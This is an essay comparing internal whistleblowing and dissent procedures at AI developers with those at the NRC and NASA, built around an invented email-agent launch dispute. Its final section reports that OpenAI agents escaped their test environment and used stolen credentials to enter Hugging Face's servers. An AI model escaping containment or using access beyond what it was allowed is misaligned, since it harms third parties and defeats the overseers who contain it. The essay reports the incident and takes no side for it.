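The informal route lets an employee ask whether the RSP applies without accusing anyone. But someone who asks a question in a chat and hears nothing for a week may mistakenly believe they have filed a report. An employee who wants the formal process can make that clear by beginning the email with "This is a formal report of suspected RSP noncompliance."

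The provision for a substitute matters because the Responsible Scaling Officer helps approve risk assessments. Without it, an employee who thinks an assessment is misleading would be reporting the officer's decision to the officer. Under the December 2025 version, a report about the officer's own behaviour went to Anthropic's president. The Future of Life Institute still gave Anthropic no points for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives or directors.

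Employees at both companies should check for later versions of these policies. The Future of Life Institute scored a version of Anthropic's policy dated 24 March 2026, and the RSP has changed since then. OpenAI still had its January policy on its website in July 2026, but that was before the reported changes to its safety teams.

### The email agent under each policy

Suppose the developer in the invented example had adopted OpenAI's policy. On 15 June, three days before launch, the decision-maker rejects the memo's request and its fallback conditions. The agent will launch to all 50,000 users with scheduled sending on. The objector tells the product lead about the plan to escalate and writes to Compliance the same day.

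The objector has found no rule that the launch would break, so this is an AI safety concern. Compliance has no fixed date for finishing its review, so the report could stall at once. The misconduct timetable, which promises an update within 30 days, would not help much. That update could come as late as 15 July, when the agent would have been live for 27 days and carried out about 13.5 million tasks. The owning team expects to close the gap by 2 July, so the update might arrive after the problem had gone. The objector should put the launch date in the report's first sentence and ask for an answer by 17 June.

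The objection could also stall over the choice of expert. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that the staff who handle reports can consult its own AI experts in confidence. The expert who knows most about scheduled sending probably works on the agent or sits next to someone who does. The objector can ask Compliance to consult someone outside the team that owns the agent, and to let the product lead correct any factual errors.

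Compliance's review will most likely end with a finding that the right person made the decision. If the decision-maker read the memo, understood the failed test and accepted the risk, that finding is correct and the review is over. But Compliance may call the decision-maker and learn that they saw only a slide that listed the confirmation step as having passed its tests and left out the ninth route. Compliance can then send the decision back with the full memo attached, which may be all the objector needs.

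If Compliance escalates the matter, the Safety Advisory Group could reply that an email feature on an already reviewed model is outside its remit. The board's committee could take an interest, but probably not within three days or in a single feature. It might be more interested if this were the fourth product in a year to launch with a known flaw in its consent checks.

Under Anthropic's RSP policy, the objection would probably stall at the first step, because the RSP is unlikely to cover scheduled email. The objector could confirm this with an informal question instead of filing a formal report. The RSP might apply if the company had published a Risk Report that said its agents could not send anything without approval. The test of 12 June would show that statement to be false, and an inaccurate Risk Report is at least arguably a matter for the RSP.

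Besides the anonymous RSP channel, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists emergency alerting and a general forum for sharing concerns. The forum is open to any subject, but there may be no particular person responsible for answering a post, so the objector should also name the decision-maker and a date. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that its whistleblowing policy covered credible safety concerns even where no specific policy was broken. If it still does, it could cover the email objection too. The policy is unpublished, but an employee can check the text.

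Launch review and a shared manager are still the better routes for most of this objection because they can change the product before 18 June. Compliance is useful for the narrower question of what the decision-maker knew.

### What other developers disclose

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, though Google's code of conduct describes ways to report concerns. By its own account to the Future of Life Institute, its internal policies are more generous than OpenAI's and cover credible safety concerns even when no specific rule has been broken. Staff can report to a board member, an ethics officer, the legal department or an outside party, among others. The company acknowledges a report within 7 days, gives an update within 30 and an outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, employees can escalate inside or outside the company.

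Google DeepMind reported no changes in 2026. Yet in that year's index, Google scored 0 out of 10 for acknowledging reports promptly and 2 out of 10 for giving feedback within three months, which is hard to reconcile with the survey answer. A Google employee can check which deadlines the internal text contains.

Meta's personnel can read its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, which is summarised in the company's public code of conduct. In mid-2026 Meta was also developing a procedure for reporting breaches of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework and specific, substantial dangers to the public from catastrophic risks. Employees would be able to report anonymously. All reports would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Chief AI Officer may well be the executive who wants the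 launch, so a Meta employee should ask who would handle a report about that officer's decisions.

xAI described a much narrower policy in late 2025. It covered violations of laws and regulations but none of the other AI safety matters in the survey, set no deadlines, and named no technical measures to protect anonymous reporters. An xAI employee who thinks a lawful product has weak safeguards would have to rely on managers. SpaceX has since bought the company, so employees should also check whether the new owner's policies apply to them.

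Microsoft is not one of the nine companies in the index. The Future of Life Institute mentions it only as a large company that, like Volkswagen and Siemens, is open about its whistleblowing system. That is encouraging, but a Microsoft engineer still can't tell from this whether the compliance office would consider an objection to a product that breaks no rule.

| Developer | Published policy | Covers a launch that is unsafe but breaks no rule? | Deadlines for such a concern | Policy score out of 10 |
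|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For RSP breaches only | Not in the published policy; yes in others, by its own account | None disclosed | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Code of conduct only | Yes, by its own account | 7, 30 and 90 days, by its own account | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | None | 5.4 |
| Meta | Summary in code of conduct | Yes, by its own account | None disclosed | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | No | None | 1.0 |

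### How far to trust the outside assessments

The scores in the table come from the Future of Life Institute, which rated each company on 29 criteria using published documents and the companies' survey answers. It gave zero wherever it had no information, so a low score can mean that a policy is bad or that it is private. The leading companies scored well on the range of reporting channels but badly on what happens after a report. No company scored any points for measuring whether its reporting system works.

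Some individual scores could mislead an objector. OpenAI received full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, but its policy promises these only for reports of misconduct. Both marks should be zero for a safety concern, which would lower OpenAI's average for investigations from 5.6 to 1.6 and its overall score, the average of five category averages, from 5.4 to about 4.6.

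OpenAI also received zero for two-way anonymous reporting, although under its policy Compliance can communicate with an anonymous reporter through the Integrity Line. Full marks on that item would bring its overall score back to about 4.8. With errors of this size, the gaps between the scores of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI mean very little.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is a preliminary review of the same policy. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the 2024 version and found that the new one fully or partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. It called the new policy the most comprehensive at any leading AI company. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so they may not have caused the changes. AIWI, too, praised the new deadlines without noting that they apply only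 to misconduct.

AIWI found three gaps in OpenAI's policy that matter to someone objecting to a launch. The policy gives employees no way to appeal the outcome. It doesn't show how independent Compliance is of the legal department, human resources and the executives. And it gives no sign that anyone monitors whether the system works. AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI may do some of these things without writing them down.

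Google's good score also conflicts with another assessment. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites an evaluation of the whistleblowing systems of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, in which Google was among the bottom three. The Future of Life Institute relied largely on Google's own answers to its survey, which may explain part of the difference.

### Do employees know and trust these channels?

There is little evidence on this. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies, and found that a large share did not know about or understand their company's internal whistleblowing system. In its anonymous survey, one respondent felt uncomfortable asking about the procedures, and another expected that using them would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". Some insiders suspected that a report would be useless, or even a trap.

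AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or surveyed, and an organisation that helps whistleblowers is likely to hear from people who distrust their employers. So AIWI's findings show that some AI employees have these fears, but not how common the fears are.

A former insider told AIWI that managers were automatically notified when someone took training on internal whistleblowing. If so, employees with a concern to report had the most reason to avoid the course, because taking it could alert their managers. A company can easily fix this by requiring everyone to take it.

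The usual reply to comparing policies is that practice matters more, and AIWI agrees, calling policies "statements – not action". One company may settle nearly every safety concern in ordinary meetings despite having a two-page policy that nobody reads, while another may have an excellent policy and quietly stop promoting the people who use it.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta inconsistent with the companies' policies. Some of that record is in dispute. OpenAI cited sexual discrimination when it fired Ryan Beiermeister, who denies the allegation, and a London tribunal dismissed one of the complaints of retaliation at Google. Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement against a former director is much better established.

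Companies' reactions to questions about their whistleblowing policies are another clue. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to have these policies published. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it. Neither Meta nor Google's parent, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about publishing a policy.

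Figures on use and outcomes would be more informative than any of this, but AIWI found that no major AI company publishes them. Anthropic has committed to monitoring and reviewing its RSP reporting system and has informally shared some information about its use. Publishing such figures is not unusual. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

Companies with more internal reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits, according to George Washington University research cited by AIWI. The research covered nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Well-run companies may encourage more reports, so the correlation doesn't show that reporting reduced the fines. But it gives an employee some reason to worry about a hotline that nobody uses.

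An employee can ask Compliance how many safety concerns it reviewed last year, how long the reviews took and whether any of them changed a launch. If Compliance can't give even rough answers, the employee should not rely on it when the launch is a few days away.

### Choosing a channel

AIWI suggests that employees first consider how likely senior management is to be unaware of the problem. If the executives don't know that scheduled messages bypass the confirmation step, telling them may be enough. If they know and have accepted the risk, another channel will help only if it has authority over them or can show that they broke a rule.

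AIWI also advises checking how the company has treated people who raised concerns and how independent the staff judging the report would be. It recommends consulting an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern. That seems excessive for a request to turn off one email feature, but sensible if the objector suspects concealment or is about to accuse an executive.

AIWI urges caution partly because 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally. The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because most people report internally first and a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. It also doesn't measure how many internal reporters suffered retaliation.

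Anonymity protects most objectors less than they might hope. Whoever wrote the email-agent memo has already signed it and spoken to the lead, so an anonymous report about scheduled sending would be easy to trace to them. A hotline protects people better when many employees have seen the same evidence and the reporter has not yet spoken up. Even then, the report should leave out details that only one person could know.

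It is usually best to raise the objection with one channel that can act on it, and to let the others know. If the objector writes separately to launch review, Compliance and a director at the same time, each may wait for the others to act, and the owning team may have to answer the same question three times. In an emergency, speed matters more than avoiding this duplication.

### Appealing when the answer is no

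Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published policy sets out a formal appeal, so an objector who thinks a review went wrong has to find another way to challenge it. The Future of Life Institute gave both companies zero on formal appeals and gave Google 5 out of 10.

The first step is to ask for a short written answer that names the decision-maker, the evidence they saw and their reasons. An appeal is worth making if the answer leaves out an important fact, or if the reviewer had a conflict of interest or answered a different question. Suppose Compliance replies that the email launch broke no policy, but the objector never disputed this. The objector can write back, "I asked whether the decision-maker had seen the failed test of 12 June. Could you answer that by noon tomorrow?"

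If that fails, the objector at OpenAI can ask Compliance to send the matter to the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee, though the policy doesn't require Compliance to agree. The objector may also be able to go to the board directly, because OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that employees can submit reports to a board member or board committee. The policy's list of contacts includes neither, so the objector could quote that answer to Compliance and ask how to submit a report this way. At Anthropic, an employee whose report concerns the RSP can ask for another leader to replace the Responsible Scaling Officer and for the disagreement to appear in the next quarterly update to the board.

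An appeal has little to correct if the decision-maker had the authority to decide, read the memo and accepted the risk in writing. The objector's dissent stays on record with the decision, and new evidence can reopen the decision. For the email agent, that evidence could come on the first day of use from the sending log, which would show how many scheduled messages had gone out without approval.

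## Do formal dissent procedures change decisions?

A formal dissent procedure entitles an employee who disagrees with a decision to a written answer from someone with authority over it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting policies don't yet show whether such procedures change decisions, because the policies are too new and the companies disclose too little about their use. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, and NASA have much longer experience with dissent procedures. Their staff, like those at AI companies, argue about technical risk with colleagues who have a schedule to keep.

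### Objecting to a draft at the nuclear regulator

Before the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues a document such as a licence approval, the staff responsible for it sign to show that they concur. Under the NRC's non-concurrence process, an employee can refuse to sign and have managers consider the reasons before the document goes out (NRC, 2020).

The employee normally has to discuss the disagreement informally first. Once the draft is circulating for signature, they tell their supervisor and the person who will sign the final document, and usually submit a form within five business days. The supervisor adds comments, a coordinator arranges a review, and an executive senior to the signer gives final approval. The NRC normally completes these steps before it issues the document, and managers may not blame the employee for the delay. If the document goes up to the agency's head of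 operations or to the commissioners, the form goes with it, a guarantee that the Google reviewers who objected to Bard did not have.

An objector from another team would probably need a manager's permission to file a dissent. Only the document's author, people on the sign-off list, and staff assigned to write or review part of it may file without permission. Anyone else can request it if they have specific information that would improve the decision. This rule discourages casual objections, but it also means that someone on a neighbouring team who happens to have seen a failed test cannot file directly.

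### Objecting to a decision already made

Once the NRC has adopted a position, staff can challenge it by filing a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO). Under the agency's directive (NRC, 2023), almost any employee or contractor can file one, whatever their part in the decision. On the form, they explain what is wrong with the position, what could happen if the agency keeps it, and what the agency should do instead. The programme does not accept anonymous submissions, but someone who wants to stay unnamed can file through a manager.

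A programme manager screens the DPO within 10 business days and may spend another 10 trying to settle it informally. If that fails, the NRC appoints a panel, normally of three people, including one from a list the employee can provide. The chair usually comes from another office, and no member should have authority over the employee. The panel writes a short summary of the issues and asks the employee to agree to it, which helps keep the panel on the question the employee raised. It then aims to investigate and report within 75 business days.

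The panel only advises. The director of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision and should answer in writing within 30 business days. A dissatisfied employee has 15 business days to appeal to the head of operations, or to the commissioners if the office reports to them. Contractors can't appeal. The 2023 targets were 135 business days for the decision and 77 for the appeal, so a full dispute could take about 45 weeks.

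Managers can act at once if a DPO describes an immediate danger. Otherwise, the disputed decision stands during the review, and the employee must carry out any work the decision requires. The NRC keeps the file for 30 years and lists closed cases on an internal website. The employee can ask the NRC to make the file public, but management decides whether to do so.

| | Non-concurrence | Differing Professional Opinion |
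|---|---|---|
| Stage | Draft | Adopted position |
| Who may file | Staff with a role in the document | Most employees and contractors |
| Who answers | An executive above the document's signer | Usually the director of the office concerned, after a panel reports |
| Does the decision wait? | Normally | Not automatically |
| Next step if refused | File a DPO | Appeal to the head of operations or the commissioners |
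| Target since March 2026 | 11–15 business days | 11–21 business days |

### How often these objections succeed

NRC staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or fewer, although the agency makes thousands of decisions. Mike King, its head of operations, gave that figure in Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). He did not say how many cases changed a decision. Even a count of formal rulings would miss some successes, because the NRC closes a case without a ruling if the two sides reach an agreement and the employee withdraws.

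An objection can go through every stage of a formal procedure and still fail. Michael Peck, a former Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that its owner had not properly shown that the plant could withstand newly assessed earthquake risks. He filed a non-concurrence in 2012 and a differing professional opinion (DPO) in 2013. The NRC rejected the DPO and then his appeal in 2014, and the reactors kept running throughout. The NRC's reasoned answer may have been correct, but the procedure did not change the decision.

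An answer can also come too late to matter. After an emergency diesel generator exploded at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, the plant's owner asked to keep a reactor running with only one such generator, first for up to 21 days and then for up to 62. The licence allowed 10. Lochbaum (2017) recounts in *NRC's Decision Making* that NRC staff filed DPOs against the agency's approval. Under the 2023 targets, the NRC could have taken about six months to answer such a DPO, which would have been about four months after the 62 days ended.

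The NRC has known about some of these problems for decades. An NRC review panel (2002) recommended an appeal stage, a 120-day maximum and steps to reduce fear of retaliation. Congress later told the agency to keep any delays caused by a DPO proportionate to the safety issue, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) gave similar advice. In March 2026 the NRC cut its targets sharply. It now ranks objections by their importance to safety, checks whether it has already answered the same point, and frees reviewers from other work.

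In two trials of the new non-concurrence process, the NRC took an average of 7.5 business days, compared with 59 in the past. King attributed the earlier delays to staff having to do these reviews on top of their normal jobs. If he is right, much of the wait had little to do with how hard the questions were. But two trials can't show whether the faster reviews are as thorough, and Nuclear News reported no trials of the new DPO process.

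### What the nuclear regulator's staff say about reprisal

The NRC forbids retaliation against people who use either procedure. Its own study, released in *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), did not find conclusive evidence that reprisal was widespread, but concluded that perceptions of reprisal may stop employees from raising concerns. The study drew on staff surveys from 2015, a focus group and feedback from people who had filed objections.

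The study gave employees' beliefs about reprisal as much weight as reprisal itself. Someone whose training course is cancelled soon after they object may wrongly blame the objection and tell colleagues, who then keep quiet. Giving beliefs this weight makes sense if the aim is to get people to speak, but it means employees can't use a survey about fear to judge how likely punishment is.

Answers from people who had filed objections would be more useful, but the NRC removed those statistics before releasing the study because so few people had filed that readers might have identified them. An AI developer that receives a handful of objections a year would have the same problem, although it could combine several years of answers before publishing them.

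Renee Pedersen, who wrote the study, had managed both procedures for years. In *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) drew a harsher conclusion from the study than its own summary did. Lochbaum was a longstanding critic of the agency, but Utility Dive noted that the Better Government Association, a watchdog group, had also warned earlier that NRC employees did not feel comfortable raising concerns.

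### Columbia: requests that took the wrong route

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing shortly after launch, and engineers saw the impact on film the next day. They could not see how badly the foam had damaged the wing, so they wanted the Defense Department to photograph the shuttle in orbit.

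The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, identified three requests for images. One came from the head of the group that studied launch film, another from a manager at a NASA contractor, and the third from the team assessing the damage. That team's co-chair, Rodney Rocha, emailed a manager in his own chain of command, in NASA's engineering directorate, instead of the managers running the mission.

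When Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, learned that someone had approached the Defense Department about images, she tried to find out who needed them. The managers she asked did not know of any formal requirement, and she ended the effort without asking the damage team. The board concluded that because the damage team's request came through engineering, mission managers saw it as something engineers would like to have rather than something the mission needed.

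The route was only part of the reason. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, so managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. NASA would normally have required proof that the shuttle was safe, but the engineers found they had to prove it was unsafe, and they needed the images to do that. Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it. He later said he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

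NASA analysts working for the board later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been very difficult but feasible if managers had recognised the damage early. A better route for raising concerns could therefore have given the crew a chance, though images might not have saved them.

### NASA's dissent route and technical authority

The board recommended that NASA create a technical authority independent of the shuttle programme, with its own funding and control over exceptions to technical requirements. NASA now has separate authorities for engineering, safety and health. They report outside the projects they oversee, so a project manager who wants to waive a safety requirement can't simply overrule the engineer who objects.

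NASA's rules for managing space flight projects also allow formal dissent. An employee can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and ask a higher level to review it. In a formal dissent, the two sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on, their different positions and their recommendations. The document goes to the next level of both project management and the technical authority. An employee who is still unsatisfied can appeal upward, ultimately to NASA's administrator.

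In urgent cases, the two sides can present the dispute orally, with everyone affected in the room, and write it up afterward. When a technical authority disagrees with a project manager, the manager may go ahead at risk during the review but has to tell the next level up. The procedure doesn't guarantee that work stops, but it makes it harder for a manager to go ahead without superiors knowing.

In the Columbia case, this would have required Rocha's team and Ham to write down together whether the team needed the images and why. Ham could still have refused, but she could not have concluded, as she did, that nobody needed them.

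### Starliner: a route that people still found hard to use

NASA had formal dissent procedures in 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule carried astronauts for the first time. Five of the capsule's thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station. Controllers recovered four and the capsule docked, but staff then spent weeks arguing about whether its two astronauts could safely return in it.

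NASA later commissioned an independent investigation, whose findings appear in The Space Review's *We failed them*. The investigators found that thrusters had also failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, and that NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without solving the underlying heat problem. Interviewees thought that forceful people at NASA and Boeing were too optimistic and lobbied for the capsule, which discouraged dissent. One compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill", and others recalled shouting in meetings.

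Some staff also believed NASA had to prove the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. Engineers had complained of the same reversed burden of proof during Columbia's last flight. Roberto (2026), a management scholar who has written about Columbia, saw many of the same problems in both missions.

Two findings are about how NASA ran the meetings. The mission managers did not publish agendas, so people felt obliged to attend every meeting in case it was the one that decided how the crew would return. Technical teams had too little time to analyse data between meetings. Employees can't use even an excellent dissent procedure well if they don't know when the decision will be made or don't have time to prepare the evidence.

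The programme had also spent 41 of the 60 months before the flight within six months of a planned launch date. When a launch always seems close, managers can treat almost any objection as too late, even if delays later leave plenty of time to address it. AI developers can create the same problem if they keep moving a release date by a few days.

Although the meetings discouraged dissent, the more cautious side won the argument about the crew. NASA brought the capsule back empty in September 2024, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX craft the following March. One of the capsule's thrusters failed on the way down, leaving no backup for one direction of control. If the remaining thruster had also failed with people on board, they would have died, according to the investigators. NASA's decision was the safer one, but it isn't clear whether anyone used the formal dissent route, so the case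 doesn't show that the route changed the decision.

### Do companies with more reports end up in less trouble?

The NRC and NASA provide detailed cases but few numbers. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, 2020), which the AI Whistleblower Initiative cites, provides many more, based on nearly two million internal reports. The data came from NAVEX, a company that runs reporting hotlines and software for tracking complaints.

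Stubben and Welch compared how heavily companies used their reporting systems with their later lawsuits and settlements, adjusting for size and other characteristics. An increase in use of one standard deviation, roughly the typical gap between a company and the average, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in total settlements over three years.

Reporting may well have caused some of that difference, since a company can fix a problem more cheaply before anyone sues. But good management could also explain the link. Adjusting for company size doesn't rule this out, because nobody can measure management quality precisely.

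Companies with more misconduct should receive more reports and more lawsuits, which would make heavy reporting look harmful. Heavy reporting was still linked to fewer lawsuits, which slightly strengthens the case that reporting helps. A more convincing test would encourage reporting at a randomly chosen half of a company's offices and compare their later problems with those of the other half.

The study also compared companies that already had a reporting system, so it can't show what happens when a company introduces one. Many hotline reports are about harassment, pay or conflicts with colleagues. A launch dispute like the one over the email agent, in which nobody has broken a rule, is quite different. The study gives companies a good reason to welcome reports, but it is only weak evidence that a formal dissent would stop an unsafe launch.

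### Can a procedure absorb dissent without changing anything?

Critics worry that formal dissent procedures let employees object without any chance of affecting the decision. An employee might spend a week on a form and get a polite response from a panel, and the launch goes ahead anyway. The company can later cite the file as proof that it listened. Meanwhile, the employee may have stopped arguing in the meetings where colleagues could still have changed their minds. The NRC's rules reduce this last risk by letting employees continue informal discussions during a case.

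Defenders reply that the procedure forces someone outside the dispute to give a reasoned answer. This helps when the decision-maker has missed something, as in the Columbia case, but less when the decision-maker understands the risk and accepts it. The benefit also depends on who gives the answer. An NRC panel is fairly independent, but the office director who can reject its advice usually heads the office that took the disputed position. NASA sends the dispute to a higher level, which is better unless the officials there also badly want the launch.

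A written answer can also help people who review the decision later. In a letter published in September by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two members of Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, asked for every non-concurrence and DPO about the NRC's rewriting of its safety rules, with management's responses. If staff had only objected in meetings, there would have been far fewer records to request. An AI developer's board could make the same request before a major release.

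A company can test whether its own procedure takes in objections without changing decisions, but the test may take years. Suppose staff file 10 formal objections a year and one in five deserves to change a decision. Even a fair procedure would have about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of producing no changes in the first year, and about a 0.1% chance (0.8^30) of producing none in three years. Three years without a change would be strong evidence that the procedure doesn't work or that the objections are much weaker than assumed. Someone outside the launch teams would have to read a sample of the cases to find out which.

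The critics are right that a procedure alone doesn't make managers want to hear bad news, and Starliner is good evidence of this. But without a procedure, an objector depends even more on having a receptive manager. A procedure seems worth having as long as employees can still argue in the ordinary way and someone checks the results.

### What an AI developer could copy

Even the NRC's new targets are too slow for many AI launches. The email-agent memo is dated 12 June, and the launch is on 18 June. A review that took 11 business days would finish around the end of June, so it would help only if the launch were delayed.

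The most useful feature to copy is the NRC's practice of holding a document until someone has answered the objection. An AI developer could hold back only the disputed feature for two business days and still launch the rest of the product on time. Because someone might use an automatic hold to delay a rival team's work, the company could allow one only when a test has failed or an approval is missing, and let it expire unless a reviewer extends it. NRC staff rarely use their dissent procedures, which suggests that an overwhelming number of objections is unlikely, though the NRC's limits on who may file and fear of reprisal may partly explain the low use.

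The company should let any employee with specific evidence file a formal dissent, including people who aren't working on the launch. A panel of three would be unnecessary, because one qualified person from outside both teams could read the test log and talk to both sides, provided their manager freed them from other work. The objector could suggest two or three candidates for reviewer, as NRC employees can.

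NASA's joint document is also easy to copy. The email-agent memo already includes the team's reply in the product lead's words, so the two sides could agree on the remaining facts in an hour. If they ran out of time, they could present the dispute in one call with the decision-maker and write it up the same day. If the decision-maker refused, the dispute could go to the next executive for a final answer within another day. The process could finish before 18 June.

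The company should also tell everyone involved who will make the decision and when. This takes almost no effort and would have helped in both the Columbia and Starliner cases.

A slower review, like a DPO, would suit standing rules better than single launches. If several products had shipped with the same gap in their consent checks, a small panel could take three weeks to decide whether the company's launch requirements should change. AI developers can often change a product after release, which NASA can't do with a capsule in flight. A late decision could therefore still protect future users, though it would not recover private messages that the agent had already sent.

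## What are the risks of going around colleagues?

Going around colleagues means taking an objection to others without first raising it with the owning team or telling the team you are doing so. An objector may be tempted to do this if their company has no dissent procedure, or has one that staff distrust. Speaking privately to a vice president has very different consequences from sending a test log to a journalist, though people tend to describe both as "going over someone's head".

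### Four ways to bypass a team

Suppose the objector in the email-agent example had seen the 1.5% failure rate and written to the product lead's superior instead of calling the lead. The superior would have forwarded the message, and the lead would have replied within minutes that the figures were out of date. The objector would have looked careless to the superior, whose support they might soon need. The gap in scheduled sending might also have gone unnoticed, because the objector and the lead found it only by comparing what they knew.

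Research on this kind of bypass is thin and mostly concerns people's own bosses. In a 2007 study by the communication researcher Jeffrey Kassing, many employees who had gone around their supervisors described damage to the relationship, although some relationships recovered or even improved. Linda Treviño and Bart Victor used invented scenarios in a 1992 study, and their respondents tended to see a person who reported a peer's misconduct as highly ethical but unlikeable. The email agent's lead has done nothing dishonest, so an objector who bypasses the lead could expect to be disliked and to get less credit for being ethical.

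If a claim posted in a company-wide channel is wrong, thousands of people will see it and fewer will see the correction. The lead also has to answer in public, which makes it harder to concede anything. One reason to post is that a reader may have evidence neither side knew about. But the Google employee's message about Bard reached nearly 7,000 people and didn't stop the launch.

A widely shared post can also leak outside the company without its author intending it, and the author would be suspected first. If each of 7,000 readers independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the post to a reporter, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.9999^7,000, or about 50%.

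A company's rules may allow employees to write directly to the board. OpenAI, for instance, has said that employees can submit reports to a director. But an employee who does this without raising the concern with the team or telling it about the letter is still going around colleagues. Directors can rarely check a technical claim themselves, so they will probably ask the executives, who may answer without the employee there to correct them. The executives may also wonder what else the employee has told the board.

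Sharing material outside the company carries the greatest risk to the objector's job, and it can't be undone. The law protects people who make some kinds of reports to regulators, but it seldom protects someone who sends a test log to a friend at another developer. In 1998 Terry Dworkin and Melissa Baucus compared 33 cases of employees fired for reporting wrongdoing. Those who had reported outside the company tended to have stronger evidence and bring about more change, but they also suffered more extensive retaliation. The study included only people who had lost their jobs, so it can't show how likely dismissal is after an outside report.

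No study has compared all four acts, so the costs in this table are judgements.

| Act | Accuracy of the objection | Working trust | Later access to information | The objector's job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going unannounced to the team's superior | The superior reads it before anyone has corrected it | Falls with the lead, and perhaps with the objector's own manager | The team may share fewer early results | Usually a small risk |
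| Posting in a company-wide channel | Errors spread widely, though readers may add evidence | Falls with the whole team | The company may close the channel or restrict documents | A moderate risk, higher if the post leaks |
| Writing directly to the board | Directors depend on executives to check it | Falls with the executives | The objector may lose sensitive work | Hard to judge; one former OpenAI employee says it led to his firing |
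| Sharing material outside the company | Recipients lack context, and errors may become permanent | Falls across the company | Can end the same day | The largest risk |

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. *OpenAI #8*, in the newsletter thezvi, summarises the account of his dismissal that he gave in a 2024 podcast interview. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI was not protecting its models and algorithms well enough against espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. After what he called a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board.

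He says HR then gave him an official warning for doing so and told him that his worry about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. When OpenAI fired him in 2024, he says, someone told him that the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

OpenAI's main official reason for firing Aschenbrenner was a leak. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, citing The Information, named him and Pavel Izmailov as the researchers. Aschenbrenner says the leak was a brainstorming document he had sent to outside researchers six months earlier, after removing the confidential parts. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027–28, which he says was already public. It also called him unforthcoming because he couldn't remember who he had sent the document to.

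OpenAI denies that he lost his job because of his warnings. A spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She also disputed his description of OpenAI's security. She said the company had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

If that is right, the board did not need Aschenbrenner to tell it about the incident. It might still have needed his opinion that the defences remained weak, which was the point of the memo. In its reply, OpenAI did not say whether human resources warned him for contacting the board. This matters more to other employees, because such a warning would discourage them from taking concerns to the board at all.

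Other things besides the memo may have caused friction. Aschenbrenner had declined to sign the staff letter demanding the board's resignation in November 2023, and he says interviewers asked about his loyalty before he was fired. He has also said he could have been more diplomatic. thezvi judged that, if Aschenbrenner's account is true and complete, the leak allegation was at best a pretext.

Aschenbrenner says a team went through all his communications. Such a search can find a fault without showing why the company looked for one. If a full search would turn up a similar lapse in half of all employees' messages, finding one in an objector's messages would reveal very little about that person. The company's treatment of others who sent similar documents to outsiders would be more informative. Aschenbrenner says such sharing was normal and that several dozen former colleagues confirmed this,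 but OpenAI has published nothing that would allow a comparison.

### Three researchers and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress later complained that OpenAI had failed to detect the incident for several days and had not released the relevant logs.

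OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation and that Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had fired all three.

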